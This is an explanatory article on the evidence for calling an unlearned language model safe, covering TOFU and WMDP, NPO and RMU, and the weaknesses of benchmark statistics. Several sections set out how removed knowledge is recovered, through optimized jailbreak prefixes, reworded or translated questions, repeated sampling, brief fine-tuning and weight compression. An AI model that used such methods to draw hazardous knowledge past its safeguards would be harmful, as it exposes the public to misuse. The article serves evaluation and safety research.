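# What evidence shows that unlearning has made a generative model safe

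## What unlearning is and what a safety claim about it asserts

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some of what it learned. The idea grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and many machine-learning researchers interpret that right as covering models trained on that data, though this is still open to debate. Deleting a whole model to honour one person's request would be extreme, so researchers looked for a way to remove only that person's contribution.

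The goal of unlearning broadened with generative models, which write text or make images instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces how it grew from removing the influence of particular training data to controlling what a model produces. People now propose using unlearning to address copyright and privacy concerns, and to remove knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon. Removing weapons knowledge is attractive because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still hold the answers, and users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusal. A model without the knowledge would have no answers to reveal. Showing that an unlearned model is safe for this reason takes several steps. The first is to state how the model was changed and what is claimed about the result.

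TOFU, a 2024 benchmark of biographies of 200 fictional authors, illustrates the main terms. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all 200 (that is, they train an already trained model a little further), then try to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. In the 10 per cent version, the 20 authors to be removed are the forget set and the other 180 are the retain set. The base model is the model before unlearning, trained on all 200. Applying an unlearning method to it gives the unlearned model, which has that name whether or not the method worked. Fine-tuning on only the 180 from the start gives the retain-only model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, say the unlearned model should behave as if nobody had ever trained it on the forget set. Since nothing else mentions the 20 authors, the retain-only model's guesses about where one of them was born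 show how a model answers when it has never learned the fact.

### Exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning

Methods differ in what they guarantee about the retain-only model. Exact unlearning guarantees the same model that retraining without the forget set would give. Because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, "the same" means the same probability distribution over possible models. Retraining from scratch meets this definition trivially but takes an enormous amount of computation. SISA, a scheme from 2021, reduces that computation. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), the developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines their outputs. To forget one author, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held that author's biography. The developer has to set this up before training, so SISA can't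 be applied to a model that already exists.

Approximate unlearning promises a model statistically close to the retrained one, and comes with a proof. A common definition borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a computation. Let $U$ be the model that unlearning produces and $R$ the model that retraining produces, both of them random. Then for every set $S$ of possible models,

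$$P[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact. The larger they are, the more room remains for traces of the forget set. Zhang and colleagues point out that the provable methods of this type need the second derivatives of the loss, which nobody can compute for a large language model, and Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all of them come from classification and do not carry over directly to generative models.

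Everything else is heuristic unlearning, in which the developer alters the weights until the model stops producing the material, and no theorem connects the result to the retain-only model. Safety work on language models mostly uses heuristic methods. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 180 papers, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe adjusting the parameters of a trained model as the main approach. They also concede that the retain-only model cannot serve as a direct reference, since full retraining is generally infeasible and outside auditors have no access to proprietary training data. Their goal is instead that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should keep everything else.

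Somebody who doubts an exact method can check the procedure to confirm that the deleted biography never entered the retrained shard. Checking a heuristic method's procedure can't show that the unlearning worked, so all the evidence must come from tests of the finished model.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. A language model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ after prompt $x$, and training adjusts the weights in small steps that make the correct answer more probable. Gradient ascent takes steps that make the forget-set answers less probable, by minimising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the forget set. This average has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that the push on the weights stays about the same size even after the answer's probability has fallen to nearly zero,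 so the model keeps moving away from where it started. On TOFU they found what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general performance quickly dropped to zero, the quality of forgetting rose briefly and then fell, and the model ended up writing gibberish.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is their repair. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and keeps only the worse one, which here is the forget-set answer. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model and $\beta$ for a positive number that the developer chooses, the loss is

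$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the two methods take the same step. Once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its old probability, the weight (with $\beta = 1$) is about 0.02 and the updates have almost stopped. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the weight stays near 1 throughout and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues report that versions of NPO were the first methods to get reasonable results when forgetting half of the TOFU data, whereas earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

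Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the answers alone and works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - c\,u \rVert_2^2}_{\text{forget}} \; + \; \alpha\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x_r) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) \rVert_2^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

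Here $M_{\text{updated}}(x)$ is the activation at one layer of the model being updated when it reads text $x$, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(x)$ is the activation at the same layer of an untouched copy. In the forget term, $x_f$ is hazardous text, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far the activation should move along it. The term is small when hazardous text produces a large, meaningless activation. In the retain term, $x_r$ is ordinary text, and the term is small when its activations stay close to those of the untouched copy. The weight of the retain term relative to the forget term is $\alpha$, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B. They started with a more elaborate method, CUT, which pushed activations from those of "an expert" towards those of "a novice". Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger,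 not because of the direction it pushed them, so a random direction worked equally well.

RMU also changes very little of the model. Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it, which are layers 5 to 7 of 32 in Zephyr-7B. The later layers keep their old weights and receive noise when the input is hazardous text.

### The WMDP results of 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on their own benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the benchmark uses questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge as a proxy. The paper dates from March 2024 and was later revised. An early announcement from the Center for AI Safety, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave 4,157 questions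 and CUT as the unlearning method. The figures below show the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after unlearning with RMU, where blind guessing gives 25. MMLU is a general test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
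| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Li and colleagues applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity because they doubted that unlearning chemistry was worth the loss of general ability. On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy in the two treated fields to near guessing and lowered the MMLU score by a point or two, a much better result than three older methods achieved. One of those, SCRUB, lowered MMLU by seven points and still left biology at 43.8. The damage from RMU was concentrated in subjects close to its targets. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4 to 25.9, which is the level of guessing, and its score on computer security fell from 65.0 to 45.0.

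They also tried to recover the knowledge. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt. It broke the base Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours on one graphics processor. That experiment used only two prompts, one per field. Further training on the cybersecurity forget set did recover the score.

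The abstract's conclusion is modest, describing the results as "suggesting that unlearning may be a concrete path towards reducing malicious use", and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* keeps that wording. In their limitations section, Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". They make a stronger claim in the introduction, where they call RMU robust because neither probes nor adversarial attacks can recover the knowledge. Two prompts and one kind of probe are limited evidence for that claim. The set-up is still in use: *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) takes the WMDP documents as its forget set and RMU as its main baseline, on Zephyr-7B and other models.

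### Deleting a record and removing a capability

Suppose one of the 20 TOFU authors were a real person who asked a company to delete her data. The company could find her biography in its training set, remove it and retrain the model. This might be prohibitively expensive, but the company would know what it had to do and when it had finished. Removing her data is separate from preventing the model from producing true sentences about her, and Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request may have nothing to do with outputs.

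Nobody can write the corresponding list for the ability to make a dangerous virus. Bogen and colleagues use the example of synthesising a toxic molecule, which a model learns as a pattern from many texts, most of them harmless. They note that removal in the strict sense works only on discrete pieces of data before training. The usual workaround, which Qiu and colleagues describe, is to collect samples about the topic and treat them as if they were the forget set. Li and colleagues did this for biology with the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "binary exploitation", had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive content, and kept those rated 9 or higher. The resulting samples describe each subject reasonably well, but they are not a list of what the models learned it from.

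So the retain-only model is harder to define here than in TOFU. Someone would have to decide whether its training data may include a virology textbook, or the general biology the textbook builds on, and each choice gives a different model. Even then, retraining might not settle the safety question. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something like him, because generative models combine what they were trained on. A model could similarly derive a hazardous step from harmless chemistry. The source of the information matters for a privacy claim, but someone worried about weapons only wants to know what an attacker can get out of the model.

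### The form of a complete safety claim

What an attacker can get out depends on more than the weights, so a claim that an unlearned model is safe has to name more than the weights. In full it runs: for this hazard, this deployed system, this attacker access and this budget, the harm obtainable stays below this threshold. Written as a formula, with $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all attacks that the access and the budget allow, $H$ for the harm from the named hazard and $\tau$ for the threshold, it is

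$$\max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}(\text{access},\ \text{budget})} H(\text{system},\, a) \; < \; \tau .$$

A claim about the maximum is hard to verify because it covers every attack in the set, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a tester can try only some of them. One success above the threshold refutes the claim, but failed attacks support it only to the extent that the tester searched well.

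Zephyr-7B after RMU shows that "the model was unlearned" fills in none of the five places. The statement doesn't specify the hazard, because the model can truthfully be called unlearned even though its chemistry score did not change. It doesn't specify the system either. Li and colleagues recommend a service that gives ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists, the base model. This arrangement is sensible, but its safety depends partly on how well the company checks who its approved users are.

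The attacker's access to the model makes the largest difference. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who uses the model through a company's interface and sees only its outputs. They leave later fine-tuning out of their threat model (their statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker can do), arguing that the company can always apply unlearning last, just before it serves the model. If the company publishes the weights instead, attackers can train the model further and, according to the paper, trivially restore the information. An attack limited to seven hours on one graphics processor is a fair first test, but that is little computing time for anyone seriously interested in a pathogen.

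Even the WMDP paper, which is otherwise careful about its assumptions, does not set the threshold and uses a score near 25 per cent instead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model would give useful and timely help to somebody planning an attack, and that a high score need not mean danger, since the model may be unable to put the pieces together. They suggest a cut-off on WMDP above which biosecurity experts would examine a model more closely. That cut-off would determine when to test further, but it does not limit how much harm a model scoring below it could do.

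## What benchmark scores measure

After RMU, Zephyr-7B did little better than guessing on the WMDP biology questions. This low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A model can also score badly because unlearning has damaged its ability to choose a letter, or because the questions aren't worded in a way that would elicit the answer. In either case, ordinary users might still get the answers by asking ordinary questions, without attacking the model.

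### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU can compare the unlearned model with the retain-only model instead of with an arbitrary target such as 25 per cent. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, begin with a statistic they call the truth ratio. Each forget-set author comes with 20 questions. For every question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same form. If $|a|$ is the length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), the truth ratio is

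$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} .$$

The exponents correct for length, since longer answers would otherwise look less probable. A model that retains the fact assigns the paraphrase a much higher probability than the wrong answers, so its ratio is well below 1. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. The paraphrase also reveals when a model has stopped reproducing that wording but still gives the true answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

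Forget quality compares the truth ratios of two models over the whole forget set. Let $F_U(r)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $r$, and $F_R(r)$ the same share for the retain-only model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, looks for the largest gap between these curves, $D = \max_r |F_U(r) - F_R(r)|$. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, and forget quality is this p-value. For $n$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method of its own, gives the approximation

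$$p \approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}.$$

A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference. The two models may behave alike, or the test may have had too few questions to detect that they don't. Suppose the gap $D$ is 0.15. In TOFU's smallest version, with two authors and 40 questions, $p$ is about 0.8, which looks like excellent forgetting. The same gap gives a $p$ of about 0.02 with ten authors and 200 questions, and about 0.0002 with 20 authors and 400 questions. With 40 questions, the gap has to exceed 0.30 before $p$ drops below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference real.

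Even a test with 400 questions can miss a serious leak. If an unlearned model still knows 20 of the 400 answers perfectly, and its ratios on the other 380 are spread exactly like those of the retain-only model, the gap is at most 0.05 and $p$ is at least about 0.7. This is true even if the 20 answers are someone's medical history.

Researchers nevertheless use high p-values as positive evidence. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) interprets any value of 0.05 or more as "indicating good forgetting". *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that adds pictures to a set of 200 fictitious authors, found that the p-value sometimes failed to reflect differences in the data, so it measures the distance between the two distributions directly. This is an improvement because a developer can't make the distance look better simply by asking fewer questions, but the result still depends on which answers go into the calculation.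 *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) ran the comparison with the original answers and with paraphrases, and found that this choice significantly affected forget quality.

### Scoring by letter and by text

WMDP has no retain-only model, so its results rest on the number of correct answers. There are at least two reasonable ways to decide which answer a model has given, and Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, set them out. Let $q$ be the question, $a_1$ to $a_4$ the four answers, and $s$ the full prompt, which contains the question, the four answers labelled A to D and the word "Answer:". Letter scoring takes the most probable next letter:

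$$\hat\ell = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid s).$$

Text scoring ignores the letters and takes the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability after the question:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q).$$

The official WMDP score uses letters. An invented question, "Which organ makes insulin?", shows how the two methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose each answer is two tokens long and the model assigns these probabilities:

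| Answer | Probability of the letter | Probabilities of the two tokens | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. the liver | 0.20 | 0.50, 0.08 | −1.61 |
| B. the pancreas | 0.22 | 0.50, 0.20 | −1.15 |
| C. the kidneys | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.02 | −2.30 |
| D. the spleen | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.01 | −2.65 |

The model's answer is D under letter scoring, which is wrong, and the pancreas under text scoring, which is right. Someone who asked the model the question directly would get "the pancreas" twenty times as often as "the spleen", yet the official score counts the model as having forgotten the answer. The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction, because a model may be able to pick the right answer from a list but not write it unprompted.

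Feng and colleagues found a large disagreement of that second kind. They put an optimized prefix (a string that a search algorithm tunes until it draws out the forgotten answers) in front of the WMDP biology questions. Accuracy rose to 53.9 per cent, nearly the base model's level, when they scored the answer letter, but was 26.3 per cent when they judged the model's open-ended answers. The paper leaves unclear how the second figure was measured, because its text refers to open-ended generation and a chart caption refers to "maximum text generation". If the model chose among four given texts, 26.3 per cent is about what guessing would give. If it wrote its answers freely, guessing would give far less, so the model still produced a good many right answers. In either case, the prefix looked about twice as effective by the letter score as by the other measure.

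Feng and colleagues also compared RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B in three formats, using the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject. For each question, they searched for the shortest added string that would make the model give the correct answer, and counted the attempt as a success if the string was short enough. When the model only had to rank the correct letter above the other three, both methods lowered the success rate slightly. When the correct option had to be the most probable of all tokens in the vocabulary, both lowered it a great deal. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate on biology and cybersecurity, whereas NPO tended to raise it above the base model's rate. A developer choosing between the two methods could therefore reach different conclusions about the same weights depending on the format. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a table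 of leakage across formats, since a model that still produces the information in another format has not unlearned it.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests also don't show what a model writes in answer to an open question. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct to target the biology part of WMDP. Some of the methods are related to NPO, others to RMU, and a few train the model to reply that it doesn't know. For each method, the researchers recorded multiple-choice accuracy and an entailment score, which measures how often a free written answer implies the correct one. They also measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and two tests that require writing, one on following instructions and one on school mathematics.

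Models unlearned with NPO and RMU had the same multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP but considerably different entailment scores. In one example, both models chose the wrong letter, D, which counts as successful unlearning on the benchmark. When allowed to write their own answers, both produced nonsense instead of any of the four options. Nonsense may be acceptable if the only aim is to keep hazardous biology from users. But it is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model that can't form a sentence on a topic would fail the test whatever its weights still contained.

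NPO also damaged performance on questions that were not hazardous. It did about as well as RMU on the multiple-choice tests of general ability but much worse on instruction-following and mathematics, so MMLU scores alone would not have shown the damage.

Multiple choice had the opposite effect on methods that train a model to decline, making them look much weaker than the rest. Fan and colleagues consider this a main reason why few people use them. The model has no chance to decline, because the software takes the most probable of four letters as its answer even if its most likely reply would be "I don't know". With written answers, the results varied much more. The best of these methods, an adaptation of direct preference optimization (from which NPO also derives), kept roughly the base model's scores on instruction-following and mathematics. A developer who wants a model that politely refuses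 would have rejected this method based on the usual benchmark scores.

### Small changes to the questions

A benchmark fixes the content of its questions as well as their format. In *Position* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues examined how much results depend on the particular questions. Of the 72 papers from that year that they surveyed, 82 per cent used a forget set and a retain set of test questions, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 per cent. In nearly all such tests, each question concerns either something to forget or something to keep, whereas real questions often concern both.

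Researchers joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forget-set author and one about a retain-set author. As hoped, a model trained only on the retain set invented a wrong answer about the first author and answered correctly about the second. The unlearned models in the researchers' examples failed to do this. One, trained with preference optimization to decline questions about the forget set, declined the whole prompt. Another used ECO, in which a classifier decides whether a question belongs to the forget set and, if so, corrupts the input. The classifier let the paired question through, and the model named both authors correctly. Both methods did well on questions about a retain-set author alone. Gradient ascent, the crudest of the three methods tested, answered retain-set questions almost equally well alone or in pairs, though its answers were worse to begin with.

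For WMDP they made an even smaller change, replacing one wrong answer in each retain-set question, taken from MMLU, with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget-set documents. They left the correct answer where it was and removed questions with words such as "except" or "not", where the new option might have been right. RMU's accuracy across MMLU dropped by 28 per cent, to near guessing. A version of RMU with extra training for robustness did worse than guessing in every category they report.

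Thaker and colleagues also gave the altered questions to the base model, and its accuracy generally went up, as one would expect when a wrong option becomes obviously irrelevant. The unlearned model's sensitivity to wording therefore came from the unlearning, not from a weakness common to all language models. This also fits how RMU works, since one virus name may be enough to trigger the meaningless activations. A hospital using such a model could find that it fails on harmless questions that mention a virus.

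A model can also score perfectly on the two smaller versions of TOFU without unlearning anything. Every TOFU question or its answer contains the author's full name, with one exception in the largest forget set. Thaker and colleagues put a filter on a model that had unlearned nothing. The filter searches for the names of the forget-set authors and replaces any matching response with a refusal. It blocked all the forget-set questions in the two smaller versions and 99.7 per cent in the largest, without blocking any retain-set answers. Similarly, ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the sentence that the testing software puts before each question. This sentence contained the word "college" for many retain-set questions but for no forget-set questions. Without the sentence, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

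Filters can be good safety measures, as Thaker and colleagues say. Their results concern particular methods from 2024, and later methods may handle paired questions better. But an ordinary user could ask any of the questions they tested. The researchers decided in advance not to use strange strings of characters, access to the weights or other languages, so the failures did not depend on a determined attacker.

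### Repeated sampling

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it picks one. Benchmarks mostly use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, because it produces the same answer each time a prompt is repeated. Chat services commonly sample instead, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If unlearning has moved the right token from first place to second, greedy decoding will never output it, but repeated sampling eventually will.

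The effect builds up quickly. Suppose one question has a 2 per cent chance of producing the forgotten answer each time, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one leak in 50 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} = 1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64 .$$

After 128 attempts it is above 92 per cent. A test with only one attempt would most likely have counted the unlearning method as successful.

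Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure, which Reisizadeh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers. Where each answer either leaks or doesn't, it is simply the chance that at least one of the $k$ leaks. To estimate it, they generate $n = 200$ answers to a question, count the number $c$ that leak, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers contains at least one of them:

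$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

The researchers then average over the questions. One example question, from MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles, asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. Under greedy decoding, a model unlearned with NPO wrote something unrelated, but the worst of 64 samples began with the right number, 669. The researchers explain that the first revealing token is hard to get, but once it appears, the probabilities for the rest of the answer concentrate sharply on the forgotten text.

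In the same example, the retain-only model, which had never seen the article, also produced 669 in at least one of its 64 samples. That number is a fairly natural guess for a replacement for 666. Repeated sampling gives a model many chances to guess an answer it never learned, so the retain-only model has to serve as the baseline. The TOFU figures below come from a small Llama model that was made to unlearn 20 authors. They use unrestricted sampling and an entailment score to decide what counts as a leak. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are other unlearning methods, and RULE is the researchers' own.

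| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| Retain-only model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| RULE (with GradDiff) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

At 128 samples, an NPO model leaks on about three quarters of the questions, but the retain-only model, which never learned the facts, also "leaks" on 62 per cent of them, through lucky guesses or mistakes by the scoring model. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence of remaining knowledge. At one sample the excess is 0.119 for the base model and 0.037 for NPO, and at 128 samples it is 0.264 and 0.123. NPO therefore removed roughly two thirds of the excess by the first measure but only about half by the second, which supports the claim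 that testing with single answers makes NPO look more effective than it is. On TOFU, at least, the results don't support the stronger statement by Reisizadeh and colleagues that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, because BLUR-NPO and LoUK stay below the retain-only model throughout. RULE stays so far below it that its behaviour can't be that of a model that never learned the facts, since such a model would sometimes guess right. That may suit a company that only wants to keep the answers from appearing, but it isn't the forgetting that TOFU was designed to measure.

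The 2 per cent calculation uses a formula that holds for one question with a known leak rate. The table shows that the formula can't be applied to an average rate across questions. If every question had NPO's average chance of leaking, 0.206 per sample, 84 per cent of them would leak within eight samples. The measured value is 48 per cent, because some questions leak easily and others hardly at all.

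Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues varied the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, and top-p, which restricts the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost flat at a top-p of 0.2, however many samples they drew, and rose when they raised top-p to 1.0. A company that serves the model can reduce leaks by fixing these settings, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can change them.

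On WMDP, RMU showed the same rise under unrestricted sampling and almost no leakage when sampling was tightly restricted. The multiple-choice results need careful interpretation, because a model picking letters at random would be right at least once in eight tries 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also graded free written answers, which avoids most of this problem, but without a retain-only model for WMDP we can't tell how much of the rise is knowledge. NPO did not leak at all, for a reason also seen in the comparison of twelve methods. When the researchers added a fifth option saying that the model doesn't know, the NPO model chose it over 90 per cent of the time, and its free answers were gibberish.

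Leak@k counts the best of a model's answers as though the user could recognise it, so for some hazards it overstates what the user gains. If one of 50 answers is right, someone looking for a phone number can ring each candidate, but someone looking for a working laboratory procedure may have no easy way to tell which version is correct.

### What comparison between methods supports

Benchmarks seem more useful for comparing methods. Letter scoring takes one pass through the model per question, and two laboratories that run the same weights on the same prompts should get nearly the same score. Applying leak@k with 200 samples per question to all 1,273 WMDP biology questions requires about 255,000 written answers and a second model to grade them. That is too much computation to repeat for each of the dozens of settings a researcher might try with a new method. TOFU has another advantage because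 the authors it covers are fictional, so researchers know exactly where the model learned about them, which is almost never true of real data.

The rankings also hold up fairly well. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the order of the methods under greedy decoding mostly stayed the same when they changed the temperature, top-p and the number of samples. In their TOFU results, however, LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO on a single sample but more after 128. Changing the format alters the rankings more, as the comparison of RMU and NPO by Feng and colleagues shows. A benchmark can therefore support the claim that one method suppresses a certain kind of answer more than another does on a given model, in a given format and with a measured loss of general ability, but it can't show that the ranking holds in an untested format.

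A high score after unlearning is more informative than a low one. Zephyr-7B's unchanged chemistry score showed that the model still had its knowledge of chemistry. A score near chance could come from a model that has lost the knowledge, one that can no longer match answers to letters, or one that breaks down whenever a virus is mentioned. Developers can therefore sensibly use the quick benchmark to discard methods that have plainly failed and keep the more demanding tests for the rest.

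## Attacker access and what prompting can recover

The tests described so far use only questions that an ordinary user could ask. A determined attacker will rephrase the questions, retry them, automate the retries and, if the weights are available, work on the model directly. The access and budget assumed in a safety claim determine which of these methods the attacker can use, and for how long.

### Five levels of access

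| Access | What the attacker can do | Where it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Ask questions and take the answers as they come | A help desk for a firm's own staff, who have little reason to attack it |
| Adaptive queries | Read each answer, revise the prompt and try again, by hand or with a program | A public chat service |
| Output probabilities | See how probable the model finds each token, as well as the text | A developers' interface that returns these figures |
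| Fine-tuning access | Train a private copy on chosen examples through the provider, without holding the weights | A hosted model that a law firm adapts to its own documents |
| Full weights | Inspect, change and retrain the model unobserved | A model that anyone can download, or a stolen one |

An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access, even if the queries are adaptive or the outputs include probabilities. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access. A company that hosts a model can limit the number of queries, filter the answers and close accounts, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights.

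Output probabilities can reveal an answer that the model never writes. Researchers at Anthropic compared the probabilities that 23 public models assigned to each question's four answer texts after unlearning aimed at knowledge of cyberattacks. In 14 of them, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the original model got right, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

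When people have a model's full weights, unlearned knowledge can return even if nobody is attacking. People routinely compress models to run them on home computers. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites a 2024 experiment in which storing each weight in four bits restored a substantial part of the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. A developer who tested only the uncompressed model would miss this.

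Preparing an attack may take more access than using it. The automated jailbreak that Li and colleagues ran against RMU needs the model's weights to search for a string of characters, but anyone can type the finished string into a chat window. Some researchers call this a white-box attack because the search uses the weights, and others call it an input attack because the string is entered as part of a prompt. Strings found on one model sometimes work on others, so keeping the weights private doesn't rule out such attacks.

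### Rewording the questions

Some early tests needed only ordinary queries. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and the gradient-ascent method LLMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the WMDP questions again in a fixed set of variations, such as using simpler wording, translating the questions, or adding a few solved questions on other subjects to the prompt. They report that accuracy rose by up to 1,750 per cent.

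That figure comes from Llama with LLMU on the cybersecurity questions, where translation into Farsi raised accuracy from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent. Both numbers are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the model mostly wrote something other than one of the four letters. When it chose a letter, it was right 51.4 per cent of the time before translation and 46.8 per cent after, much like the original model. Dividing overall accuracy by these rates gives the share of questions it answered, about 2 per cent before translation and about 38 per cent after. Translation made the model answer more often but no more accurately, so LLMU seems mainly to have stopped it from answering.

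Guessing can't explain the recovery in the biology results. Llama with LLMU went from 3.0 to 37.4 per cent, though the original model scored 71.0. On the broader task of forgetting biology as a whole, the best variation brought Llama to 39.6 per cent with LLMU and 37.6 with RMU, compared with 69.6 before unlearning.

None of the prompt variations worked on Llama with RMU when WMDP was the target. Its accuracy stayed close to guessing even on the questions it answered. But about 20 minutes of training on unrelated web text, using one GPU, raised its biology score to 72.0 per cent, slightly above its score before unlearning. Testing with these prompts alone would not have revealed that the knowledge could be recovered.

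### Adaptive prompting

A fixed list of variations covers only a few of the queries an attacker could try. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) let the attacker adapt its queries. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, released the paper in August and presented it on Microsoft Research's blog on 30 November as *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the biographies of all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods.

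Two of the methods, SPUL and ICUL, leave the weights alone and add material to the prompt. Their forget quality fell to 0.001 and 0.006 when they were used to suppress 20 authors, so the researchers did not attack them. The other four methods were NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and AltPO, which also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers. SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.999 with two authors to forget. That test had only 40 questions, which makes it easy to pass, as the arithmetic for TOFU showed, but SimNPO and AltPO also scored above 0.98 with 20 authors and 400 questions.

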